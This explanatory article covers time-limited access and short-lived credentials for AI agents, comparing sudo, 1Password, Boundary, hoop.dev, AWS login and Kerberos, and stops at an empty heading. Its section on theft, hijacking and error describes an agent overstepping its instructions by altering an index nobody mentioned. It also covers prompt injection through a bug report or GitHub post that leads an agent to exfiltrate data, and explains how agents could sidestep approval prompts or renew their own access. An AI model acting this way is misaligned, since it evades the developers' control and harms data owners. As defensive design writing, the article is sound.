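# Time-limited access for AI agents and other automated tools

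## What is time-limited access, and what is it meant to prevent?

Time-limited access is permission to use a computer system that expires automatically after a set period. The usual alternative is a key that works until somebody cancels it. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools such as a command line, where users type instructions to a computer. An agent that deploys software or alters a database needs access to things it can break, so the people who work with it have to decide how long that access should last.

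### One migration, two ways to allow it

Suppose a developer wants an agent to apply a database migration, a scripted change to the structure of a live database. This one splits a column of the customer table in two and rewrites every row, which takes 20 minutes. The database accepts commands only from callers who present a credential. A credential is data that a service accepts as proof that a caller may act, such as a password, key, token or certificate.

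The quick way to give the agent access is to write the database password into a configuration file that the agent can read. That password is a persistent key, a credential that works until someone revokes or replaces it, or that expires only after months. It is also a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it, from any machine. The arrangement is common. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, observes that agents in practice inherit whatever credentials are already in the developer's environment. When the migration finishes, the password is still in the file. Stopping it from working requires revocation, which means cancelling a credential or grant before it expires, and somebody has to remember to do it.

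The other way is to approve a 30-minute window. At 14:00 the developer confirms a request in the terminal, and the tool records a grant, a permission specifying who may do what, to which target and until when. This grant lets the agent alter the database's customer table until 14:30. The half hour is the access window, the period in which a tool may act under one approval without asking again. The grant's scope is the set of actions and targets it covers. The agent finishes at about 14:20, leaving about ten minutes of unneeded access, compared with months under the stored password.

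The 14:30 deadline is an absolute limit, counted from the approval, and using the access does not extend it. An idle limit restarts at each use, so a five-minute idle limit would close the window five minutes after the agent's last command. A grant can also be session-scoped, meaning it works only within one identified session, such as a terminal, a connection or an agent run. A second agent in another terminal would then need its own approval.

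### An approval and a credential can expire separately

"A 30-minute window" can mean a time limit on the approval or on the credential. If the approval expires at 14:30, the tool may act without asking until then. If the credential expires at 14:30, the database stops accepting it at that time. A credential that stops working by itself after minutes or hours is called a short-lived credential. A system may put a time limit on the approval but not the credential, or the reverse.

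A tool can hold the ordinary database password, use it for the agent until 14:30 and then ask the developer for approval again. The timer in sudo, the Unix command for running a program with another user's privileges, works this way. The password doesn't change, so anyone who copied it while the tool was using it can still connect next month. Alternatively, the database can issue a password that expires at 14:30, while the tool also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new short-lived ones. At 14:29 the tool fetches a new password, and the agent continues without the developer being asked.

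| Arrangement | The agent after 14:30 | A thief with a copied credential after 14:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing approval, persistent password | Continues without asking | Can connect |
| 30-minute approval, persistent password | Must ask again | Can connect |
| Standing approval, 30-minute credential | Continues with a new credential | Cannot connect, unless the copy includes the refresh token |
| 30-minute approval, 30-minute credential | Must ask again | Cannot connect |

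A time limit forces an agent to ask for access again only if the agent can't bypass the tool that enforces the limit. An agent that can read the database password can open its own connection and ignore the limit. A credential broker prevents this by keeping the password in a separate program, which makes the authenticated connection for the agent. The agent then has no password to copy, but it can still send harmful commands through the broker.

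This distinction is older than AI agents. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may use an object. It separately defines a "prescript" as a rule to follow before access that creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), makes much the same distinction. It discusses remembered approvals such as "allow once" and "allow always" under human oversight, and expiring tokens under credential management.

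### Theft, hijacking and error

Three things can go wrong with the developer's arrangement, and a time limit bears on them very unequally.

The first is theft, in which somebody copies the credential and uses it elsewhere. For example, a malicious package on the developer's laptop could read the configuration file and send the password to a stranger, who connects that night from another country. This can happen even if the agent did nothing wrong or wasn't running. One of the incidents Ganesan collects involved a worm called Shai-Hulud, which stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into the packages those developers maintained. The tokens were long-lived and worked from any machine.

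In a hijacking, an attacker takes control of the agent without stealing its credential. The attacker does this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. For example, the agent might open the bug report that prompted the migration and find an instruction to copy the customer table to an outside address first. If it complies, it uses valid access from the expected machine within the approved half hour. Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which a malicious post in a public GitHub code repository caused an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents.

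An agent can make mistakes without being attacked. It may confuse the test database with the live one, or decide that deleting and rebuilding the table would be faster. Or it may finish the task correctly at 14:20 and spend the remaining ten minutes tidying up an index that nobody had mentioned, which exceeds its instructions even if the result is harmless. Kim and colleagues distinguish such mistakes from cases where an agent follows injected instructions, although both can leak or corrupt data. The distinction is useful here because a filter that catches every malicious bug report won't stop an agent from picking the wrong database.

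A password stolen at 14:10 is worthless after 14:30 if the database has stopped accepting it. A table deleted at 14:10 is still gone.

### Least privilege

The general argument for giving a program less access comes from the same 1975 paper, in which Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms (reprinted for a computer-security course in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*). The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They say its main benefit is to limit the damage from "an accident or error", whereas security engineers now cite it mostly as a defense against intruders.

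The principle does not mention time, but it implies a time limit. If a job takes 20 minutes, a privilege that lasts a year is more than the job requires. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University applies this reasoning in its guidance for programmers. A network program may need an administrator's powers to capture raw traffic but not to analyse it, so it should give up those powers after the capture.

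Two of the other principles also apply to access windows, and they conflict. "Fail-safe defaults" means that the system denies access unless specified conditions are met. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this because people notice its failures sooner. A mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing it, and users complain at once, whereas a mechanism that excludes people tends to fail by admitting them, which can go unnoticed in normal use. Expiry and revocation differ in the same way. If the developer sets the window too short, the migration stops and the developer finds out, but if the developer forgets to revoke a stored password, there may be no sign of the mistake for years.

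Access windows fit less well with the principle of "complete mediation", which requires a check of authority at every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder say that any proposal to save effort by remembering the result of an earlier check should be examined sceptically. An access window relies on such a remembered result. If the developer approves access at 14:00, the tool treats that approval as valid for whatever the agent attempts at 14:25. A window therefore reduces privilege if the developer would otherwise have issued a permanent key, but relaxes control if the developer would otherwise have been asked each time.

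### Why Kerberos tickets expire

Kerberos, the login system that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for Project Athena, its campus computing network, is a well-documented early example of access expiry in practice. Kohl and Neuman (1993), in *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)*, name Saltzer, the project's technical director, among the people behind the original design. A prototype went into production in September 1986. When Steiner, Neuman and Schiller (1988) described the system in *Kerberos*, it served 5,000 users on 650 workstations.

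Users had complete control of those workstations, so a mail or file server could not rely on a workstation to identify its user correctly. Typing a password for every request was also impractical. Kerberos uses tickets instead. The user enters a password once at login, and the workstation receives a ticket-granting ticket, which it later uses to obtain tickets for particular services. Each service ticket contains the names of one user and one server, the workstation's network address, a session key, the time of issue and a lifetime, all encrypted so that only that server can read or alter them.

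In *Designing an Authentication System*, Bryant (1988) uses an invented conversation between two MIT developers, Athena and Euripides, to explain why tickets expire. Their first tickets have no expiry date. Euripides points out that he could copy tickets a colleague had left on a shared workstation and use them "for all eternity". Athena proposes a program that destroys tickets at logout. Euripides replies that users will forget to run it, and that it would not stop him from using copies he had already taken from the network. So they add a timestamp and a lifespan of eight hours, roughly a working session.

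Athena then points out a flaw in this fix. If the victim logs out after two hours, a thief who has copied the tickets has about six hours left to read files and run up printing bills. The network address in the ticket is only a partial obstacle, since Euripides has already explained how he would change his own machine's address to match. Kerberos therefore adds an "authenticator", a single-use message that the workstation encrypts with the session key and sends with the ticket. A thief can produce authenticators only by stealing the session key as well as the ticket, and they work only until the ticket expires.

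Because tickets expire, a thief can use a stolen one for only a short time compared with the life of the password, as Neuman points out. The workstation erases the password from memory after login and keeps only credentials that expire. Steiner and colleagues state that, if nobody has tampered with its software beforehand, the workstation retains nothing that would let someone impersonate the user after the ticket expires. A new service ticket can never outlast the ticket-granting ticket used to get it, so one that a program fetches seven hours into an eight-hour login lasts at most an hour. Steiner and colleagues describe choosing the lifetime as a tradeoff between security and convenience, because the user must type the password again after each expiry.

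The designers of Kerberos also saw that an unexpired ticket is weak evidence of what its owner wants. Kerberos therefore requires fresh approval for one sensitive action, changing a password. The ticket-granting service will not issue tickets for the password-changing service, so users must type their old password, however recently they logged in. Otherwise, a passer-by could change the password at an unattended workstation.

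They reported that they had no solution to what they called the proxy problem, which is how a user can let a server obtain other services on the user's behalf. Delegating a migration to an agent is a similar problem.

### What agents change

At Athena, the person who typed the password was normally the one using the tickets. Ganesan gives three reasons why credentials designed for people work less well for agents: agents read untrusted text as part of their work, they start other programs, and they act at machine speed without a human checking each step.

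A coding agent routinely reads bug reports, documentation and other people's source code, any of which may contain instructions that lead it to misuse its access while its credential is still valid. A ticket's limited lifetime stops a thief from using it after it expires, but a hijacked agent can do harm before then.

Other programs that the agent starts can also get the password. To run the migration, the agent may open a shell, which starts a migration tool, which installs a missing package. Kim and colleagues report that the instructions for many agent frameworks direct developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are named values that a program normally passes on to the programs it starts. Each program in the chain can then read the password, and Ganesan notes that the agent's own safeguards do not monitor what those programs do.

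An automated agent can do much more than a person before a time limit expires. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, gives the example of an analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget. That one instruction could become hundreds of separate operations in a few seconds. South concludes that expiry by time alone is "ill-suited for high-velocity agents". South's argument rests on a scenario, and Ganesan's paper is likewise a design without a full implementation, so neither measures how often time limits fail in practice. But it is hard to dispute that a thirty-minute limit, though tight for a person typing commands, is loose for a program that can empty a database table in the first second.

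South also describes the opposite problem, in which some tasks outlast the agent's first token because the agent is still working hours or days after the instruction. Kerberos handled expiry by having the user type the password again, which works only if the user is still there.

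## How does an access window in a command-line tool open and close?

Kerberos counted a ticket's lifetime from when it was issued. Some current command-line tools restart the clock with every command. Tools also differ in which programs may use an open window and what happens to a job still running when it closes. sudo and 1Password's command-line tool keep the timer on the developer's machine. HashiCorp Boundary and hoop.dev, which are gateways between developers and the servers they work on, keep it on the gateway.

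### sudo's timestamp record

A user who types `sudo` in front of a command normally has to enter their own password. By default the command then runs with the powers of root, the account that can change anything on a Unix machine. To spare the user from typing the password again for the next command, sudo saves a timestamp record in a file. Miller (2023), in *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, the manual page for the format of that file, lists the record's fields. These are the ones that decide who may use the window and for how long:

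- the user account whose password sudo checked
- the terminal or, in another type of record, the parent process, which is the program that started sudo
- the session ID, a number that identifies one login session in that terminal
- the time when that login session or parent process started
- the time of the last sudo command

The next time the user runs sudo, it looks for a matching record and checks how long ago the last command ran. If that was less than five minutes ago, sudo runs the new command without asking for a password and updates the record to the present time. The window therefore closes after five minutes without a sudo command. A user who types the password at 14:00 and runs another sudo command at 14:04 has until 14:09, and a command at 14:08 extends the window to 14:13. Sudo uses a clock that never runs backwards, if the system has one, so changing the computer's date can't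 extend the window. If possible, it uses a clock that also keeps counting while the machine sleeps.

Originally, sudo kept one empty file per user and used the file's modification time as the timestamp. Later versions also recorded the terminal, but operating systems reuse terminal numbers. If a user logged out and a new login under the same account got the same terminal within five minutes, the new login could inherit the open window. Version 1.8.6p7 added the session ID to prevent this, and version 1.8.22 added the start time, which Miller says stops reuse after logout "in most cases".

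Administrators can change the five-minute window. ManKier's *sudoers*, a copy of the manual for sudo's settings, explains that a value of zero makes sudo ask every time, while a negative value keeps the window open until the machine restarts. The built-in default on Debian and Ubuntu is 15 minutes, according to Datadog's *Require Re-Authentication When Using the sudo Command*, a rule for checking servers. Ubuntu 25.10 replaced the original program with sudo-rs, a rewrite in Rust. In *Sudo-rs is now default for Questing Quokka*, a thread on Ubuntu's forum, one user posted an error message that shows sudo-rs rejecting a negative value.

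The record has no field for a command or a target. A separate policy file lists the commands that each user may run through sudo, and entering the password once opens the window for all of them. For many developers, that means every command on the machine. A developer who types the password to update a package at 14:00 has also authorised the next sudo command from that terminal, even if it deletes the database's files at 14:03.

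sudo consults the timer only when it starts a command. A migration that began at 14:04 carries on after 14:09, because nothing checks the record again while it runs. The same goes for a root shell, which is a command line that sudo opens with root's powers. Commands typed into that shell don't pass through sudo, so by default the user can leave it open all afternoon. The ManKier manual describes two settings that change this. `intercept_authenticate`, which is off by default, works together with a feature that intercepts the commands a shell starts, and makes sudo ask for the password again once the timestamp is out of date. `command_timeout` sets the longest time that any one command may run, after which sudo terminates it. That second setting is a limit on the work itself and has nothing to do with when the user last typed a password.

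### How sudo recognises an agent

By default, sudo keeps one record per terminal and doesn't distinguish between the people and programs using it. If a developer types the password at 14:00 and at 14:02 starts an agent that runs its commands in the same terminal, the agent's first sudo command runs without a prompt. *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of intrusion techniques, describes how malware can exploit the same gap by watching the timestamp file and running sudo commands while the record is fresh. If an administrator has turned off the separation between terminals, the malware can do this from any terminal.

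Agents often run commands in the background, without a terminal. In that case, sudo falls back to keeping a separate record for each parent process. Miller (2018), in *sudo changeset 11171:26c527166a0c*, extended this fallback to the sudo records that OpenBSD stores in its kernel, and noted that ordinary per-terminal records already worked this way.

For such an agent, the length of a window therefore depends on how the agent launches its commands. If it runs every command in one open shell, the commands all have the same parent, and one password covers them until five minutes pass without a sudo command. If it starts a new shell for each command, and that shell starts sudo, every command has a new parent. sudo then finds no matching record and requires the password again, but there is no terminal in which to type it. The developer probably doesn't know which method the agent uses, and an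 update to the agent could change it.

An administrator can make the behaviour more predictable with a stricter or a looser setting. The `requiretty` setting makes sudo refuse to run without a real terminal. The record type `global` uses one record for all of a user's sessions, so a password typed in any terminal also lets an agent running in the background under the same account use sudo. sudo-rs does not offer `global`. Johnsson (2026), replying to a bug report in *sudoers-rs nolonger seems to support timestamp_type*, wrote that the project fixes the type to one record per terminal and does not seem to plan a global one.

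### 1Password's terminal sessions

1Password is a password manager, and its command-line tool, `op`, lets programs fetch the passwords and keys stored in it. According to 1Password's *Security model*, the first use of `op` in a new terminal window or tab brings up a prompt from the desktop app, and the user does not enter a password in the terminal. The prompt names the account and the application requesting access, such as the Mac terminal programs iTerm2 or Terminal. The user confirms with a fingerprint or an Apple Watch, or with the device's password if the Mac has neither.

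An agent's request from inside Terminal would presumably also carry the name Terminal, so a developer working in the same window may have trouble telling from the prompt whether their own command or the agent's caused it.

The app ties the approval to one terminal, much as sudo does. On macOS, it builds an identifier from the terminal's number and start time, so a later terminal that gets the same number does not match. The identifier isn't secret and doesn't grant access by itself. On macOS and Linux, the approval extends to sub-shells, which are command lines that programs start from within that terminal. An agent that the developer launches there, and any shells the agent opens, can all use `op` without another prompt. On Windows, commands in a sub-shell need their own authorisation, so the same agent could trigger a series of prompts.

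The session ends after ten minutes without use or 12 hours after the approval, whichever comes first. Each use restarts the ten-minute count but does not extend the 12-hour limit. 1Password's *Authorization model* lists three other ways to end the session: locking the app, running `op signout` in the authorised terminal, or running `op signout --all` in any terminal. Locking the app cancels the approvals for every terminal. A process that is already running when its authorisation ends may finish its task and exit.

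Each 1Password account needs its own approval, which covers the whole account. After approval, any `op` command in the terminal can use the account, and so can any shell plugin (an add-on that supplies a stored credential to another company's command-line tool).

1Password accepts the risk that a program with root's powers on the same machine may be able to access the accounts without authorisation while the app is unlocked. An agent has those powers during an open sudo window. A developer who types a sudo password in the agent's terminal may therefore also be letting the agent bypass the 1Password prompt.

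### Boundary sessions

HashiCorp Boundary puts the time limit on the network connection. An administrator registers each server or database as a target and sets how long a session with it may last. HashiCorp's *Sessions* defines a session as "a set of related connections between a user and a host", optionally with credentials for that host.

For the migration, the steps would be roughly as follows. The developer logs in to Boundary, and the agent runs `boundary connect postgres` with the name of the target. Boundary's controller, the server that holds the rules, checks whether this user may open sessions with this target. If so, it creates a session with an expiry time and a connection limit, and fetches any credentials that the administrator has attached to the target. The command then opens a proxy, a relay for network traffic, at an address on the developer's machine. The database program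 connects to the proxy, which passes the traffic to a Boundary worker, a server that connects to the database.

The default duration of a Boundary session is eight hours, according to HashiCorp's *Targets*. Boundary counts the time from when the user authorises the session and receives a token, even if they don't use it to connect until later. In the example in HashiCorp's *Manage Sessions*, a user authorises a session at 15:18:14, and the later connection shows an expiry time of 23:18:14.

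The connection limit is the total number of connections that a session may make over its life, including those already closed. HashiCorp used to set the default to one, but now sets no limit. A limit of one restricts an agent less than an administrator might expect. In *Target Maximum Connections (Session Connection Limit)*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user complained that they could still open several SSH logins with the limit at one. Another member replied that this was probably because every `boundary connect` starts a new session with its own count.

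In an exercise in HashiCorp's *Connect to your first target*, the reader limits sessions on a test target to 15 seconds and opens an SSH login, a remote command line, through Boundary. After 15 seconds the connection closes and the terminal displays "Session has expired". When the reader instead cancels a session by hand, the server's log records that the worker cut the connection. Modifying or bypassing the program on the developer's machine would not let an agent avoid the cutoff, unless it could reach the database by another route.

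If the migration is still running at the deadline, it loses its connection to the database. The database will normally undo the changes if the migration runs as a single transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But a script that commits its changes in batches may leave half the customer table in the old form.

A session also ends early if an authorised user cancels it or an administrator deletes the user, the target or certain other records it depends on. But Boundary checks permissions only when a session starts. If the administrator removes the developer's permission to use the database at 14:10, a session that opened at 14:00 continues. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted engineers to be sceptical of relying on the remembered result of an earlier check in this way.

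For SSH and Windows remote-desktop targets, Boundary can supply the credential directly to the target, so the user never holds it. It can't do this for general TCP targets, such as databases, so it gives the credential to the user, and an agent could copy it. HashiCorp states that Boundary revokes a session's credentials when the session ends.

Boundary also has an idle limit, and HashiCorp's *connect* says that Boundary closes an unused session when the time since its last connection reaches that limit. The user can lengthen the idle limit or turn it off with a command-line option, but the administrator's limit on total duration still applies.

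Boundary checks a standing permission, so none of these steps requires a person to approve the particular job. HashiCorp's *Just-in-time approval workflow* explains how companies can add human approval by connecting Boundary to a tool such as Slack or PagerDuty, which alerts on-call staff.

### Timed approval in hoop.dev

The hoop.dev gateway can require human approval before it opens a connection. An administrator chooses which databases and servers require review and which groups of colleagues may approve requests for them. A developer, or an agent using the developer's login, then runs `hoop connect prod-postgres --duration 30m`. The terminal waits while the gateway shows reviewers who is asking, for which database and for how long. If a reviewer approves, the terminal shows that the connection is ready and when access will expire.

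The administrator can cap the duration and can require approval from each of several groups, such as database staff and the security team. The gateway automatically approves administrators' own requests, so an agent that runs under an administrator's login would open its own windows with no reviewer involved.

Reviewers approve a period of time without seeing the commands, which the developer or agent may not have written yet. In hoop.dev's example, the user reads the pending orders from a production database and then changes the status of one of them under the same approval. A reviewer who had agreed to debugging might not have expected the second command. Where that matters, hoop.dev offers a separate mode in which reviewers approve each command.

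The approval applies to a user and a named database or server. In hoop.dev's *Time-based Sessions (JIT)*, a user with ten minutes of access can disconnect and reconnect without another review. hoop.dev's announcement of the feature, *Time Based Sessions*, gives the example of a one-minute window in which the user opens an interactive connection and also runs a single command through `hoop exec`. A second agent using the same login would presumably have access during the window too, even from another terminal.

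When the time is up, new connections need a new approval, but according to hoop.dev's troubleshooting advice, a session in active use "may not terminate immediately". A migration that overran its half hour might therefore finish, but an agent might also keep its connection open and use it for something else. An administrator can end the session at once by revoking the access.

### The designs compared

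| | sudo | 1Password's `op` | Boundary | hoop.dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is inside the window | Programs in the same terminal, or with the same parent process if there is no terminal | Programs in the same terminal, except that sub-shells on Windows need their own approval | Programs that connect through the session's proxy | The approved user, on one named database or server |
| Idle or absolute limit | Idle, 5 minutes by default | Idle, 10 minutes, and absolute, 12 hours | Absolute, 8 hours by default, plus an adjustable idle limit between connections | Absolute, for the duration requested |
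| What the approval covers | Every command that the policy file allows the user | One whole 1Password account | One target, under a standing permission | Any command on that database or server |
| Where the limit operates | On the user's machine, in sudo | On the user's machine, in the desktop app | On Boundary's servers | On hoop.dev's gateway |
| Running work at expiry | Continues | May finish its task | Loses its connection | May continue until the session ends or an administrator revokes access |

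### An agent that runs a command every four minutes

Suppose a developer gives an agent a long maintenance job at 09:00, and every four minutes the agent runs a command that needs privileged access. If the access comes from sudo and the agent stays in one terminal, the developer types the password only once, because each command restarts the five-minute timer a minute before it would run out. The window is still open at 09:00 the next day, after 360 commands.

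1Password's ten-minute limit never takes effect either, but its absolute limit ends the session at 21:00, after 180 commands, unless someone locks the app first. A Boundary session with the default duration closes at 17:00, after 120 commands. A two-hour grant from hoop.dev expires at 11:00, after 30 commands, although an agent that has kept one connection open throughout might run a few more.

Shortening the idle limit would not help much, because an agent that works without pausing can keep a one-minute window open as easily as a five-minute one. Datadog's rule, which accepts any sudo timeout from zero to 15 minutes, has the same weakness. It limits the time between commands but not the total time the window stays open, except when the timeout is zero and sudo requires authentication for every command.

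Idle limits make more sense for the situation that Fedora's *sudo timeout* describes, in which someone leaves a workstation unlocked and unattended and an attacker sits down at it. If nobody has typed a sudo command for five minutes, the user may well have left the desk, so closing the window is sensible. When an agent is running commands, activity in the terminal no longer shows that a person is there. The developer can go to lunch while the agent's commands keep the window open for the agent and for anyone who sits down at the unlocked machine.

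An idle limit can also close the window too early. If the agent runs the 20-minute migration as a single sudo command and then needs sudo again to restart a service, the five minutes have run out and sudo prompts for the password. The timer therefore interrupts an agent that runs one long command but not one that runs 360 short ones, though neither pattern is a sign of greater danger.

A local tool can enforce an absolute limit without a gateway. ssh-agent, which despite its name is not an AI agent, holds a user's private SSH keys in memory so that other programs can log in with them. The OpenBSD manual describes an option that sets a default maximum lifetime for loaded keys, which the user can override for a particular key. If the limit is one hour, ssh-agent removes the key from memory an hour after it was loaded, however often programs have used it. The key itself doesn't expire, so servers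 still accept it, and a program that can read and unlock the key file can load it again.

An absolute limit brings a person back into the decision only if the agent can't renew the access itself. The four-minute agent loses its Boundary connection at 17:00, but at 17:04 it can run `boundary connect` again and start another eight-hour session, if the developer's Boundary login is still valid and the company hasn't added an approval step. hoop.dev would send a new request to a reviewer at 11:00. 1Password would require a fingerprint at 21:00, and if the developer had gone home by then, the job would wait until morning.

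## How are short-lived credentials issued, renewed and revoked?

Many tools renew short-lived credentials automatically so that nobody has to log in every few minutes. One example is `aws login`, a command that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, added to its command-line tool in November 2025. AWS (2025) presented it as a way to avoid the long-term access keys that developers otherwise create for their tools.

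### From browser sign-in to API call

Suppose the customer database runs on AWS and the agent has to back it up before the migration. At 14:00 the developer types `aws login`, which starts this exchange:

1. The command-line tool generates a random string of 43 to 128 characters. It also computes a hash of the string, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original.
2. The tool opens AWS's sign-in page in the developer's browser and sends the hash along.
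3. The developer signs in, or picks a session that is already active. AWS then directs the browser to an address on the developer's own machine, where the tool is waiting, and includes a single-use code.
4. The tool sends AWS the code and the original string. AWS hashes the string and, if the result matches the hash from step 2, returns the credentials.

The exchange follows OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving programs access to accounts. The hash is part of an extension called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which AWS uses in case another program on the machine intercepts the code in step 3. That program couldn't exchange the code without the original string.

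The temporary credentials last at most 15 minutes, according to *create-oauth2-token*, AWS's reference page for the exchange. The tool saves them, along with a refresh token, in a file in the developer's home directory. When the agent runs the backup command, the tool reads the credentials from the file and signs the request with their secret key. AWS checks the signature and starts the backup. The developer typed the password into the browser, so neither the tool nor the agent ever had it.

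The credentials expire at 14:15, and the developer probably won't notice. In AWS's code library for the Ruby programming language, *login_credentials.rb* handles renewal. It first rereads the file that holds the credentials, in case another program has already renewed them. If they are still about to expire, it sends AWS the refresh token, receives new credentials and a refresh token, and replaces the file.

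These renewals can continue until the sign-in session ends. The settings for the user or role determine how long the session lasts, up to 12 hours. A developer who signs in at 14:00 can therefore keep an agent working until 02:00, through 48 sets of credentials, before having to log in again.

### What a thief can copy

The temporary credentials, the refresh token and the session each have their own lifetime. A thief's access is limited to 15 minutes only if they get the temporary credentials and nothing else, as might happen if a program printed them to a log. Credentials issued at 14:00 and copied at 14:05 would stop working by 14:15.

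A malicious package that copies the whole file also gets the refresh token, which the tool stores with the credentials by default, according to AWS's *Login credentials provider*. The thief can then renew the credentials from another machine until the session ends, possibly at 02:00. AWS requires a private key to use the refresh token, but the Ruby library reads that key from the same file. The length of exposure depends on the longest-lived credential the thief could copy, so here it is up to 12 hours.

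AWS accepts the same refresh token more than once while it remains valid, so a thief could renew credentials without necessarily interrupting the developer's renewals and exposing the theft. The thief's renewals might still appear in the customer's activity log, where AWS records token exchanges along with the caller's network address.

An agent that can read the developer's home directory can read this file too. A developer could instead run the agent in an isolated environment and pass it only the temporary credentials. The agent would then have to stop after 15 minutes unless someone supplied new ones.

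If the developer suspects a theft at 14:20, changing the password makes AWS refuse the next renewal. AWS also refuses if an administrator has removed the developer's permission to make the exchange. Credentials already issued could still work for up to 15 minutes unless AWS cancels them separately. The `aws logout` command signs the developer out of one profile or all of them, but if it only clears the local file, a copy on the thief's machine would be unaffected.

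### How a service checks expiry

Refusing to renew a credential is easier than revoking one already in use, because some services never check with the issuer whether a credential is still valid.

A short-lived credential can carry its own expiry date, which the issuer signs with a private key. Any service with the matching public key can verify that nobody has altered the date, then compare it with the clock. The check is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. Kerberos tickets work in a similar way, but with encryption instead of a signature.

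The main weakness of short-lived credentials is that they are hard to revoke early. If the developer decides at 14:10 to revoke a credential that expires at 14:30, every copy still has a valid signature and an expiry time that hasn't passed. The issuer has to notify each service that might accept the credential, and any service that misses the message will keep accepting it for another 20 minutes.

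Other credentials point to a record on a server. GitHub's npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, issues tokens of this kind. According to npm's *About access tokens*, a token is a string of hexadecimal digits, and npm records which packages it covers and when it expires. The owner can delete a token from the website or the command line. If the owner loses access to a package, the token loses it too, even if nobody remembers the token exists. This design comes closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of checking authority at every access.

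The drawback is that every request depends on the record. If the server that holds it goes down, the service must either refuse everyone or admit callers it hasn't checked. Operators can store the results of recent checks to get through an outage, but then a revoked credential may work until the stored result expires.

Short lifetimes with automatic renewal are a compromise between checking for cancelled permissions at every use and relying on the expiry date alone. The issuer checks its records at each renewal, so a cancelled permission lasts no longer than the current credential, even if services check only the expiry date.

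### Rivest's argument against revocation lists

In the late 1990s, computer scientists argued about the expiry and revocation of certificates, which are signed statements that link a public key to a name or a permission. To cancel a certificate before it expired, its issuer normally added it to a certificate revocation list, which the issuer signed and republished at intervals, such as every week. Anyone relying on a certificate was supposed to download the latest list first.

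In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Rivest argued that most systems could do without such lists. His main objection was that they let the wrong party decide how recent the evidence must be. In his example, an electronic badge checker controls the door to a sensitive room. Whoever runs the door suffers if it admits a person the company fired yesterday, so they may want proof of employment at most a day old, which a weekly list can't provide.

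Rivest proposed instead that the person seeking entry present a recently issued certificate. Someone who has just lost their job can't get a new certificate, so the badge checker doesn't need a list of revoked badges. The issuer also makes a simpler promise, that the certificate is "good until the expiration date. Period." Rivest acknowledged that issuers might be tempted to choose lifetimes that were too long, leaving the people who accept the certificates with the risk.

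Rivest handled stolen keys separately from the expiry of ordinary certificates. The owner of a stolen key would use it to sign a "suicide note" declaring the key dead, and send the note to a network of bureaus that shared such notices. Other key owners would show a recent certificate from their bureau stating that it had received no evidence of theft. The system therefore needed a second kind of certificate, which helped only after somebody had reported the theft.

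*A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”* (McDaniel and Rubin, 2001) argues that the original paper's objections to these lists rested partly on assumptions about where people would use them. It analyses three kinds of system and concludes that in some of them lists were the most efficient way to announce revocations. *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation* (Li and Feigenbaum, 2001) gives the example of a company's internal web server that handles requests from many employees, where it is more efficient for the server to download one list than for every employee to fetch fresh proof that their certificate is still valid.

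Li and Feigenbaum nevertheless agreed with Rivest that whoever accepts a certificate should decide how recent the evidence must be. They proposed a simple test, in which *t<sub>u</sub>* is the time of use, *t<sub>f</sub>* is the last time the issuer is known to have stood by the certificate, and *d* is the greatest delay that the accepting party will tolerate. An unexpired certificate passes if

*t<sub>f</sub>* ≥ *t<sub>u</sub>* − *d*.

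Suppose the database requires confirmation of a certificate's validity that is no more than ten minutes old (*d* = 10 minutes), and the agent connects at 14:25. Confirmation from 14:12 is too old. The agent needs proof issued at 14:15 or later, which can be either a new certificate or a revocation list that doesn't include the old one. Expiry and revocation are therefore two ways of meeting the same requirement. A smaller *d* reduces the risk of relying on outdated confirmation but increases traffic.

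They also observed that a thief may have a private key long before anyone discovers the theft. Revocation can't help until somebody notices, whereas expiry works even if nobody does. Once the developer knows about the theft, the value of revocation depends on how much time the credential has left. Being able to revoke a credential matters little if it expires in ten minutes, but waiting ten hours for a session to expire would be reckless.

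### Credentials for one build job

A build job is a script that a service runs automatically, often to test or publish software after a code change. Nobody is there to sign in, so developers have often stored a persistent key with the service. *Stop rotating npm tokens delete them*, an engineering post from the blockchain software project Optimism, describes the 2023 breach of CircleCI, a company that runs build jobs. Malware stole a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The attacker then copied customers' stored settings, including their npm tokens.

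GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for build jobs, creates a new token at the start of each job. The token gives access only to the repository that contains the job's script, and it expires when the job finishes. An `aws login` session, by contrast, can continue for hours after the work is done.

The token also has a maximum lifetime in case the job doesn't finish. On GitHub's machines, a job can run for at most six hours. On a customer's own machines, it can run for five days, but GitHub will refresh the token for only 24 hours. For longer jobs, GitHub suggests a personal access token or another method of authentication, so a developer with an unusually long task may go back to using a longer-lived credential.

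A job that needs access to another company's service can use identity federation, in which one service accepts a signed statement from another about who is making the request. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, calls its version trusted publishing. The owner of a package registers a build script as a trusted publisher. When the script runs, the build service signs a token that identifies the script. As PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains, PyPI verifies the signature, looks for a matching registration and issues an upload token that lasts 15 minutes. If owners have registered the same script for several packages, the upload token covers all of them.

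This arrangement leaves no publishing key stored between jobs for a thief to copy. The registration remains, though, so anyone who can change the script could presumably publish a malicious version.

### npm's move to shorter lifetimes

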